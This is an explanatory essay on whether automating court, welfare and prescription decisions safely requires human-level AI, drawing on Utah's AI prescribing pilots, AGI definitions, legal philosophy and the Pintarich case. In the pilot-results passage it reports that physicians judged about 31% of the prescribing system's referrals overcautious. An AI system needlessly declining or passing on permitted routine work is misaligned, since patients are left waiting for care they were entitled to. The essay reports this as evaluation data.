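# Does safely automating high-stakes institutional decisions require human-level AI?

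## The question and the terms it depends on

Courts, hospitals, tax offices and welfare agencies decide many individual cases every year, and for decades they have passed parts of that work to software. Some of this software applies written rules, some estimates risk from past records, and the newest kind can read a case file and write an opinion on it. These decisions are high-stakes because a wrong one can take away a person's income or liberty or harm their health.

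Some people think that only human-level AI could safely automate high-stakes institutional decisions. Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some who hold this view conclude that institutions should leave the decisions to humans, while others expect AGI before long and want institutions to prepare for it. Critics of the second group raise the miracle objection, which is that a plan that works only if AGI arrives in time simply assumes that it will. Most of the systems that institutions now run are far narrower than AGI, and they have had both successes and failures.

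### Three decisions

When an agency recalculates a welfare payment, for example, it works out the amount for the next period from the claimant's earnings, the size of the household, perhaps the rent, and the rates set by law. It may also find that it overpaid before and that the claimant owes a debt. Much of this is arithmetic once the agency has the facts, but the facts can be hard to establish, such as whether a grown son who sleeps on the sofa belongs to the household or which month a late wage counts towards. An underpayment hurts the claimant and anyone who lives on the claimant's income. An overpayment costs the public money, and it also hurts the claimant if the agency later demands repayment. The agency can correct either error by paying or waiving the difference, but it cannot reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

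The US tax authority already automates a similar decision. Its Automated Correspondence Exam software handles audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low earners. According to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), the software targets these returns because they are simple enough for rules to process. The paper attributes part of the high audit rate among recipients, and its unequal effect on Black single mothers, to that design.

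In a bail decision, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The judge has the charge, the criminal record, the history of past court appearances and whatever the two sides say at a short hearing. Many American courts add a risk score, which software computes from some of the same records. If the judge releases someone who then flees or commits a crime, the victims and the public bear the harm. If the judge jails someone who would have returned to court, the defendant loses days or months of liberty, which later release cannot restore, and perhaps a job. Needless detention is also hard to detect, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned.

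The easiest working example to follow is the renewal of repeat prescriptions. In January 2026 the US state of Utah began a trial in which a chatbot from Doctronic, a health technology company, processes renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the steps. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about the prescription and the patient's medical history, and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it makes a referral, meaning it passes the case to a person instead of deciding it.

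The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI system to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

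The system has less information than a patient's regular doctor would. It relies on the patient's answers and a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record may add: recent laboratory values, a new diagnosis that the patient does not mention, a pregnancy, or a discharge note showing that a hospital stopped the drug. The patient bears most of the harm from an error. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Inquirer that the list of about 190 renewable drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. A doctor may not notice in time to stop the drug before it causes a serious bleed, which is irreversible. Refusing a renewal also carries a risk. The memorandum cites an estimate linking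 failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

### Narrow, general-purpose and human-level systems

A narrow system is software built for one kind of decision, such as a benefits calculator or a bail risk score. It may use written rules or a statistical model. A general-purpose model is a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text) that can attempt many kinds of task. It need not be human-level. The distinction blurs in practice because a company can restrict a general-purpose model to one job. For example, a chatbot that may only renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list does the work of a narrow system, even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

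Defining human-level AI takes more care. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, proposed "levels of AGI" that separate performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or the range of tasks it can do to a given standard. From the "Competent" level upwards, the scheme compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out people who do not know English.

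| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Computing with people doing the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
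| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The last column records a judgement from three years ago and is no guide to current models, but the table's structure is less dated. AlphaFold has the top performance rating, even though it can only predict the shapes of proteins. Software could likewise forecast missed court dates better than any judge without coming any closer to AGI.

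A general rating describes the minimum performance over most tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%. An AI could therefore receive a general rating and still do badly at the one task a court or clinic wanted it for. Morris and colleagues also treat some self-management skills as prerequisites for generality. These include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, and a good referral depends on the second skill.

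Bullock and colleagues adopt the "Expert AGI" level, which requires a system to perform at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than "human-level" usually suggests. Morris and colleagues think their Competent level, at the 50th percentile, best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. In their introduction, Bullock and colleagues set an even higher standard, describing AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities on all decision-making tasks.

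Other definitions measure different things. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults could not do a judge's or a pharmacist's job, so a system might meet that definition and still fall short of the officials it replaced. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality on five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they do this to fix what they see as a fault in the Morris scheme, that it offers only "narrow" and "general".

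Some researchers doubt that the term "AGI" is worth keeping. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that its popularity gives a false impression of agreement, and they count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone. One is the variety of tasks a system can do. Another is whether the data it faces resembles its training data, which matters to an institution whose next applicant may be unlike any previous one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts to measure that progress lack robust comparisons with human performance, so any claim that a general system has reached the 90th percentile needs checking against the performance of people who do the job.

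### Degrees of automation

A system's capability is separate from how much an institution lets it decide. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and stress that designers need not choose the most autonomy a system could support. They also expect full autonomy to become workable only at the Virtuoso level of capability or above. Virtuoso is one level above the one Bullock and colleagues have in mind.

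A coarser division is enough for institutional decisions. In decision support, the system advises and a person decides. In full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Full automation with appeal lets the affected person take the result to a human with the power to change it, while full automation without appeal does not. An appeal helps little if it concludes after the harm has happened, and a defendant in jail or a tenant behind on the rent may be harmed within days.

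A bail score that the judge reads before ruling is decision support. A rule that releases every defendant below a certain score, with no judge involved, is full automation. Doctronic's pilot is decision support because a licensed practitioner authorises each renewal, although the human share of the work can be small. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "the AI is still doing all the work".

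A newer Utah pilot automates prescribing in stages. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and answers about medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician has to check every prescription in advance until the app has treated 100 people. The app then prescribes on its own for another 400, and a physician looks over those prescriptions each week. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% once a month. These checks are useful, but they are not an appeal, because the physician rather than the patient picks the cases. Patients can also message a licensed physician at any time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), which is closer to an appeal.

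### What "safely" can mean

Most often, "safe" means that a system makes fewer errors than the officials it replaces. The Utah office relies partly on this meaning when it argues that requiring full health records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet. It says that busy clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue certain refills from dispensing history alone. The office also concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the customer, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

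This comparison needs a human error rate, but the office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. The pilot's early results do not provide that rate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations; for the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. More importantly, their agreement with the system does not show how often doctors working alone would have erred on the same requests.

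"Safe" can also mean free of catastrophic or uncorrectable errors, however many small ones remain. Utah's restrictions on the list of drugs serve this aim. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and it wanted patients on certain blood thinners to answer screening questions, with any worrying answer sending the case to a physician. Under the Nolla agreement, the app can move to a stage with less supervision only if it matches the reviewing physician in at least 95% of cases and misses no "hard stops", the cases in which a patient does not qualify for the drug.

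In a third sense, treatment is safe only if the person can contest it, which means being able to learn the reasons, dispute them and obtain redress for a wrong. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for prescription renewals made under the Utah pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello, had raised the same worry about accountability for errors.

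The bail case shows how these meanings differ. In a hypothetical court that hears 1,000 defendants a year, the judges make 200 mistakes. They jail 120 people who would have come back and stayed out of trouble, and they release 80 who abscond or offend. Software that replaces the judges makes 150 mistakes, jailing 90 people needlessly and releasing 60 who abscond or offend. The software makes fewer mistakes than the judges, so it is safe in the comparative sense.

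One of the 60, however, kills the woman who reported him. He had threatened her in a message that was in the police file but not in any field the software reads, and any judge who opened the file would have held him. This is an exceptional case, meaning one whose decisive feature the rule or model was not designed to consider. The software has therefore failed the test of avoiding catastrophe. The 90 people in jail also have no way to challenge their scores. Giving each of them a prompt hearing before a judge who could overrule the software would make the process contestable, but it would not have prevented the killing, because the man was not in jail.

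### The argument in premises

The argument below depends on two more terms, discretion and judgement. Discretion is the freedom that law or policy leaves an official to choose between outcomes. Judgement is how a good official uses that freedom when no rule settles a case in advance, by weighing the particulars, deciding the case and answering for the result.

1. High-stakes institutional decisions need judgement.
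2. Judgement needs general intelligence.
3. So institutions can automate these decisions safely only with human-level AI.

The dispute in Utah is largely about the first premise. The state's AI office describes renewals as "routine, guideline-based" work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replied in a letter of 20 April that each of these refills "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a clinician has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

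Bullock and colleagues give a version of the second premise. Drawing on earlier research in public administration, they say that narrow AI should decide alone only where a task is clear, repeatable and fairly simple, and should otherwise support human decisions. AGI, by contrast, could produce "artificial bureaucrats" that can exercise judgement in increasingly complex work. Reaching the conclusion from there requires also assuming that the general intelligence needed for judgement is human-level, and that a system without judgement cannot be safe in whichever sense of "safe" is being used.

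People draw opposite advice from the same three lines. One conclusion is not to automate these decisions, because existing AI falls short of what they require. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, comes close to this position in HealthDay's report, where he says that AI should not practise medicine on its own and that he doubts it can meet the standards that apply to humans. The Utah board took a milder position, asking the state to suspend the pilot pending discussion and offering to help find safe ways of using AI in medicine.

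The other conclusion is that institutions should automate because AGI is coming. Bullock and colleagues write that, with AGI, good governance would "essentially demand widespread automation of governance tasks", and that most such tasks would be assigned to an AI agent by default. They urge governments to anticipate near-AGI capabilities within the next decade. But they also call for institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and they expect that some work, including in-person welfare assessments, may stay with human professionals.

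## Why judgement is said to need general intelligence

The argument's second premise is that judgement needs general intelligence. Most of the reasons given for it are older than today's AI. Some come from legal philosophers and scholars of bureaucracy, who asked what an official does when a rule gives no clear answer. Others come from critics of AI research, who asked what a computer would need in order to do the same.

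### What judgement adds to a rule

The standard example, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used in a 1958 essay, is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but a dictionary will not settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of clear cases, surrounded by cases where competent speakers can disagree about whether the word applies. Hart called this feature open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

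Hart thought careful drafting could not remove open texture, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in the cases they miss. A council that banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about electric toy cars. If a child brings one, the rule does not settle whether a little quiet matters more than the child's game, so someone has to decide.

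Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same year, thought that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined residents who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the council probably did not mean to ban memorials. If Hart is right, a program could decide the core cases and refer the rest to a person. But if Fuller is right, a program that checks only whether the word "vehicle" applies will miss exceptions among the cases that look like core ones.

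Hart wrote mainly about judges. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made a similar point about police officers, teachers and welfare workers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) summarises his view that these officials make policy whenever they apply it. For example, police officers who never ticket drivers slightly over the speed limit have in effect raised the limit. Lipsky's idea of discretion is wider than the discretion a law expressly grants. It includes declining to enforce a policy as written when strict enforcement would defeat the organisation's goal.

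Zacka (2018), a political theorist, spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. He writes that the directives such agencies inherit are often vague and conflicting. In *When the State Meets the Street*, he argues that public policy works only if front-line staff can interpret these directives and find compromises between competing values. Staff do not always do this well. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that a teacher who waives a course requirement for any student who asks may end up favouring men, because women are less likely to ask for exceptions.

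Legislatures often deliberately create decisions that require judgement. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal laws, gives examples in *Automated decision making* (2025), including whether someone is a "fit and proper person", whether someone has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. OPC warns officials who request such laws that Senate committees will check whether an automated system could inflexibly apply preset criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case.

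The moral ideal behind that warning is individual justice, which Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. He also distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, which can conflict with it. A housing officer who forgives one tenant's late rent because of a funeral has treated her as an individual, but the next tenant, whose equally good reason the officer never hears, has grounds for complaint. Binns raises a similar worry about automated systems that involve people, since some applicants may get human attention and others may not.

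Nobody could follow this ideal completely. A doctor who considers a patient's case on its own facts still relies on what happened to other patients. In a more workable version, the decision-maker would let an unusual fact count even if no earlier case contained it.

According to Endicott and Yeung (2021), several legal scholars claim that analysing large datasets could fit rights and duties to each person more precisely than general rules can. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictions from such data get their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law's authority has come from careful evaluation of the person.

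If software records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an agency with 100,000 past cases has seen fewer than a tenth of them. A statistical model can still assess the unseen combinations by estimating what each fact contributes across all the cases and adding up the contributions. This works well when a fact means roughly the same thing whatever accompanies it, but badly when a particular combination changes what it means. Alkhatib and Bernstein add that, for a rare combination, collecting ten or even a hundred times more data may produce only one further example. The software may also not record the fact that decides the case.

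### Revising a category while using it

Alkhatib and Bernstein's main claim is that officials can adjust a category before they decide a new kind of case, while a trained system's categories can be corrected only afterwards. Officials make this adjustment by thinking about what the policy is for. The system applies the categories it already has until its designers correct them, usually because someone has complained.

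Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008, mothers protested against how the company treated photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook made an exception. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about what the exception was for, and their answers shaped the category. An image classifier given the same photographs sorts them according to its earlier training and removes some.

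The two researchers argue that more training data would not solve this because the world changes after engineers collect the data. YouTube's software stopped showing advertisements on videos by transgender people because it classed them as sexually explicit. When the creators removed the word "transgender" from the title and changed nothing else, the advertisements came back. Public discussion of gender had changed faster than the software, which could make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone corrected it.

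One remedy is to have a person review any case in which the system has low confidence. Alkhatib and Bernstein support this but do not think it is enough, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence about a case unlike any in its training data. So they put more weight on appeals. For instance, a bail system could show which past defendants it treated as most similar, so that the judge or the defendant could explain why the comparison fails.

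In Australian aged care, human assessors collect information about a person, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool sets the person's level of support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors could not override the result, and that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had got worse were placed at a lower level. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025. That figure does not give the tool's error rate, since some requests may have had no merit and some people with good grounds may not have asked.

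Alkhatib and Bernstein compare a working algorithm with an official who has the time and will to think, but many officials have neither. A tired caseworker may apply last year's category as mechanically as a classifier would. But a caseworker can be asked to reconsider immediately, while a classifier will give the same answer until someone retrains it.

Part of the claim no longer holds, because language models can refine a category before they decide a case. An institution can give a model its written policy and an unusual case, and have it consider the policy's purpose before answering. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) describe a technique called "tree of thoughts", in which a model develops several readings of a word such as "reasonable" and compares them.

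The refinement is lost, though, unless someone records it and supplies it to the model in later cases, whereas Facebook's moderators carried their answers forward from one photograph to the next. Another problem, Linna and Linna note, is that language models often express high certainty in wrong answers. They explain that a judge must recognise when the evidence is too weak and then rule against whichever side had to prove the point. A model that cannot tell how sure it should be may guess at the facts instead.

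### What critics thought computers lacked

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. He counted judging among those tasks, though John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had argued in a debate with him that judges know nothing that we cannot tell a computer.

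Weizenbaum argued that some human understanding comes only from living a human life. A judge who decides where a child should live after a divorce knows what it is to depend on a parent from having been a child, an experience no computer has had. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might produce rulings, even correct ones, but thought it would reach them on grounds no person should accept.

Weizenbaum's claim differs from the second premise. An AI that matched skilled people at every cognitive task would still never have been a child, so his argument would rule it out as a judge too. The argument is also mostly moral, and better software does not refute it. But language models have made its technical background out of date. ELIZA understood nothing of what its users typed, whereas a current model can discuss a bereavement at length and pick out details that matter to the bereaved. Whether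 that amounts to understanding is still disputed.

In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can match experts only by thinking as they do. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. Actuarial formulas, which combine a few facts using fixed weights, have also matched experts at some predictions without imitating them.

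The Susskinds' point is a good answer to the claim that a machine must fail because it does not think like a judge, but it does not show that a particular machine succeeds. In chess, everyone agrees on who won. But when a tribunal decides whether a jobseeker made reasonable efforts to find work, the main check on its answer is whether other careful people find its reasons convincing. Testing software on such decisions therefore requires using those people's opinions as the standard, and they may disagree.

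In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody could write down everything people know as explicit facts and rules, as many AI researchers then hoped to do. To work out why a diner left a restaurant without paying, for example, one may need to know about burnt food, lost wallets, pride or a call from a hospital. A program given those facts would still need to work out which of them bear on this diner. A rule for deciding relevance would need a further rule about when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they deal with the world through skills and habits rather than by looking up facts.

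The expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules, supported his argument. They could do well within a small area but failed when something unexpected came up. But his wider conclusion, that digital computers would lack everyday knowledge, no longer holds, because language models have absorbed a great deal of it from text without anyone having to list it. A current model can explain why moving to a boat without a refrigerator is a problem for a patient who takes insulin.

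Dreyfus considered systems that learn in the 1992 edition of his book, where he doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and a human body. Linna and Linna similarly think that language models still show significant limits in common sense because they lack experience of the physical and social world. They discuss this as a difficulty for AI judges but do not test any model. Common sense of this kind affects a model's answers, so experiments with language models on legal cases are better evidence than either side's theory.

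Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) after neural networks had become successful, so his argument is harder to dismiss as out of date. He distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which he defined as careful thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. He thought that neither deep learning nor any other approach proposed at the time would lead to judgement, though he did not say that machines could never have it.

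Suppose a bail file lists a conviction from a year when the defendant was four years old, according to the date of birth on the same page. A risk score counts the conviction. A judge who notices the discrepancy stops, because the file cannot be right and the judge cares more about finding out what happened than about completing the form. Judgement in Smith's sense involves this readiness to give the facts priority over the record.

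A language model might also notice the date. For Smith, it would still matter whether the model was trying to get the facts right or had merely produced the kind of remark often made about such files. The defendant would be spared a wrong score either way. Smith's distinction is therefore more relevant to whom to hold responsible, and to how a system might behave in cases its training did not cover, than to whether it makes more mistakes than a judge. Like Weizenbaum, he asks for something that general intelligence alone may not provide.

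### Why anything might matter

Researchers sometimes call a problem "AI-complete" when they believe that only artificial general intelligence could solve it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class, because they can all be efficiently translated into it. In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Erik Mueller suggested that solving any one AI-complete problem would likewise solve the others. Proposed examples have included understanding language and dealing with unexpected circumstances in the real world. An official handling an exceptional case does something very close to the second.

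The analogy between AI-complete and NP-complete problems is weaker than it looks. Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate other problems into it, but nobody has shown how to translate every task that needs intelligence into deciding a custody dispute. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has proposed a formal definition of AI-completeness along these lines, but the definition does not prove that judging is AI-complete.

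Past guesses about which tasks are AI-complete have also gone wrong. Some researchers thought that machine translation was, but programs built only for translation were in everyday use before chatbots, and language models now translate well while it remains unsettled whether AGI has arrived. A defender of the classification could answer that the programs still struggle with passages that require knowledge of the world, so they have solved only the easier part of translation. But an institution may need to automate only the easier part of its work if it can refer hard cases to a person.

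A stronger argument for the second premise rests on the facts of cases rather than on wisdom, bodies or caring. Suppose a welfare agency cuts a payment when a claimant misses an appointment without good reason. One claimant missed hers because the only bridge out of her village had closed. Another stayed away because his former partner, who used to beat him, had started work at the front desk. An official needs to know something about roads to recognise the first reason and something about domestic violence to recognise the second. The next claimant's reason may involve banking or the care of sick animals.

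Almost any fact about the world could be decisive for someone, so no one can list all the decisive facts in advance. To recognise that a fact matters, a decision-maker has to know enough about it to connect it with the purpose of the rule. To do this for any case, a system would need to know about more or less everything that people know about, and to apply that knowledge to situations no one had prepared it for. Most people would call that general intelligence. Referring exceptional cases does not easily solve the problem, because the system has to recognise them first.

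This argument wrongly infers that one decision-maker must know everything that might matter in some case, when no single case depends on all of it. Human judges know little about most subjects. They rely on witnesses, experts and, above all, the parties, who have a strong incentive to point out what helps them. The claimant can say that the bridge was closed, and understanding her explanation is much easier than thinking of bridges unprompted. But some parties are less able to help in this way. The man who is afraid of the front desk may not want to say why, or may not know that the reason would count, whereas an experienced caseworker might guess it.

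The argument also falls short of its conclusion, because it shows only that a decision-maker without limits on its cases needs broad knowledge. Human-level AI would also have to match skilled people at many tasks that no welfare officer performs. A language model may know about bridges, domestic violence and sick animals and still be worse than people at designing an experiment or running a business for a year. Morris and colleagues allowed for such a system by separating the range of tasks from the level of performance. It is still uncertain whether a system with broad knowledge will use it in the one case where it is needed.

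Institutions also limit what decision-makers may consider. Rules of evidence keep some facts out of court, claim forms cover only certain items, and eligibility criteria reduce a person's circumstances to a few questions about income, age and household. A judge in an ordinary debt case must ignore how much the lender needs the money. Rules on the burden of proof narrow the task further, because the judge has to decide only whether one side has proved its point, without establishing the full story. Linna and Linna think AI could already handle some repetitive small claims through digital forms, with an appeal to a human judge, and they recommend starting with simple cases.

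Narrowing a decision to the facts on a form leaves out others that can make a case exceptional, and the form's designers may omit something that the law itself treats as relevant. Legislatures know this and often add an open phrase, such as "special circumstances", that allows decision-makers to consider the excluded facts. According to Linna and Linna, such phrases are especially hard for language models because applying them takes social norms and common sense that nobody has fully written down. Human judges have no complete list to consult either, so the lack of one alone doesn't show that a machine would do worse. The case for general intelligence is strongest where the law uses these open phrases and weakest where it fixes the list of relevant facts, as with a payment that depends on earnings and rent.

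### *Pintarich* and the mental process

The premise also has a legal version, in which a machine's decision may not count in law, as well as being unwise. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a newly claimed right to have a person decide one's case. European data protection law has adopted this right, and Huq saw American law moving the same way, especially in criminal justice. Australian judges considered a related question in a dispute about a letter.

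The case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Federal Court of Australia decided in 2018. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The law allowed this on several grounds, including that special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke with Pintarich about paying a lump sum, but the two men had different understandings of what the sum would cover.

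Celantano then entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter to Pintarich. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included interest. That was about $318,000 less than the full debt. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office told him that it would cancel only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already decided the matter in 2014 and could not decide it again.

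All three judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They relied on an earlier judge's statement that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an act that makes it final. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He even believed, mistakenly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority therefore held that the tax office had sent a letter but had not made a decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought such cases were unlikely to arise very often.

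Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He proposed that courts look at the circumstances from the outside, asking whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and had deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typed copy without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and that using a computer template should make no difference. He also thought it artificial to treat the letter as a binding decision about the payment date but not about the interest.

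The majority's test supports the second premise less than it might seem to. Celantano, a human with general intelligence, failed the test because he had not turned his mind to the request. The majority did not consider whether a machine could have a mental process, and they described their test as a general statement that might not fit every issue.

Their approach can also hurt the people it might be expected to protect. If a letter that no human thought about is not a decision, an agency may be able to withdraw it, as happened to Pintarich. Kerr's approach would hold the agency to what its computers send out. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, largely sides with Kerr and warns that people harmed by automated errors may have little redress unless the law changes what it counts as a decision. She regards the High Court's refusal in October 2018 to hear a further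 appeal as a missed opportunity.

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that lets a computer decide. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 agencies. By October 2025, at least 23 agencies had authority to automate decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, although only four of them disclosed that they did so. This growth supports Kerr's expectation that automated decisions would become ordinary.

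According to iTnews, a 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would go further and let computers make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". Such a law could make a computer's output legally valid without improving it. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would allow automation where officials would ordinarily use their judgement, and would make the results harder to review.

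Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill introduced on 7 September, takes the opposite approach. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

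## Decisions that narrow systems make well

For most of a century, psychologists have compared formulas with experienced professionals at predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee will reoffend or a patient will recover. The formulas have usually been at least as accurate, even though they contain no general knowledge of the world and the professionals had studied the case. This is evidence that such judgements don't require general intelligence.

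### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist, collected the early studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial prediction, a fixed rule combines the information in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on the same outcome. In all but one, the rule was at least roughly as accurate as the experts.

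*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison on a much larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 136 studies from psychology and medicine. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the rule was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close. More experienced clinicians did no better against the rules. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, although one might expect human insight to help most there.

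The rules can be simple. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes, but in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that much cruder weights often work too. In one of his examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students years later, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding up test scores, college grades and the quality of the applicant's college, with equal weight on each, gave a correlation of 0.48.

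Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. A committee member may give more weight to grades in the morning and to a charming letter in the afternoon, but a formula treats identical applicants identically. Dawes also reported that a formula fitted to an expert's own past predictions tends to predict better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's general policy without the day-to-day variation.

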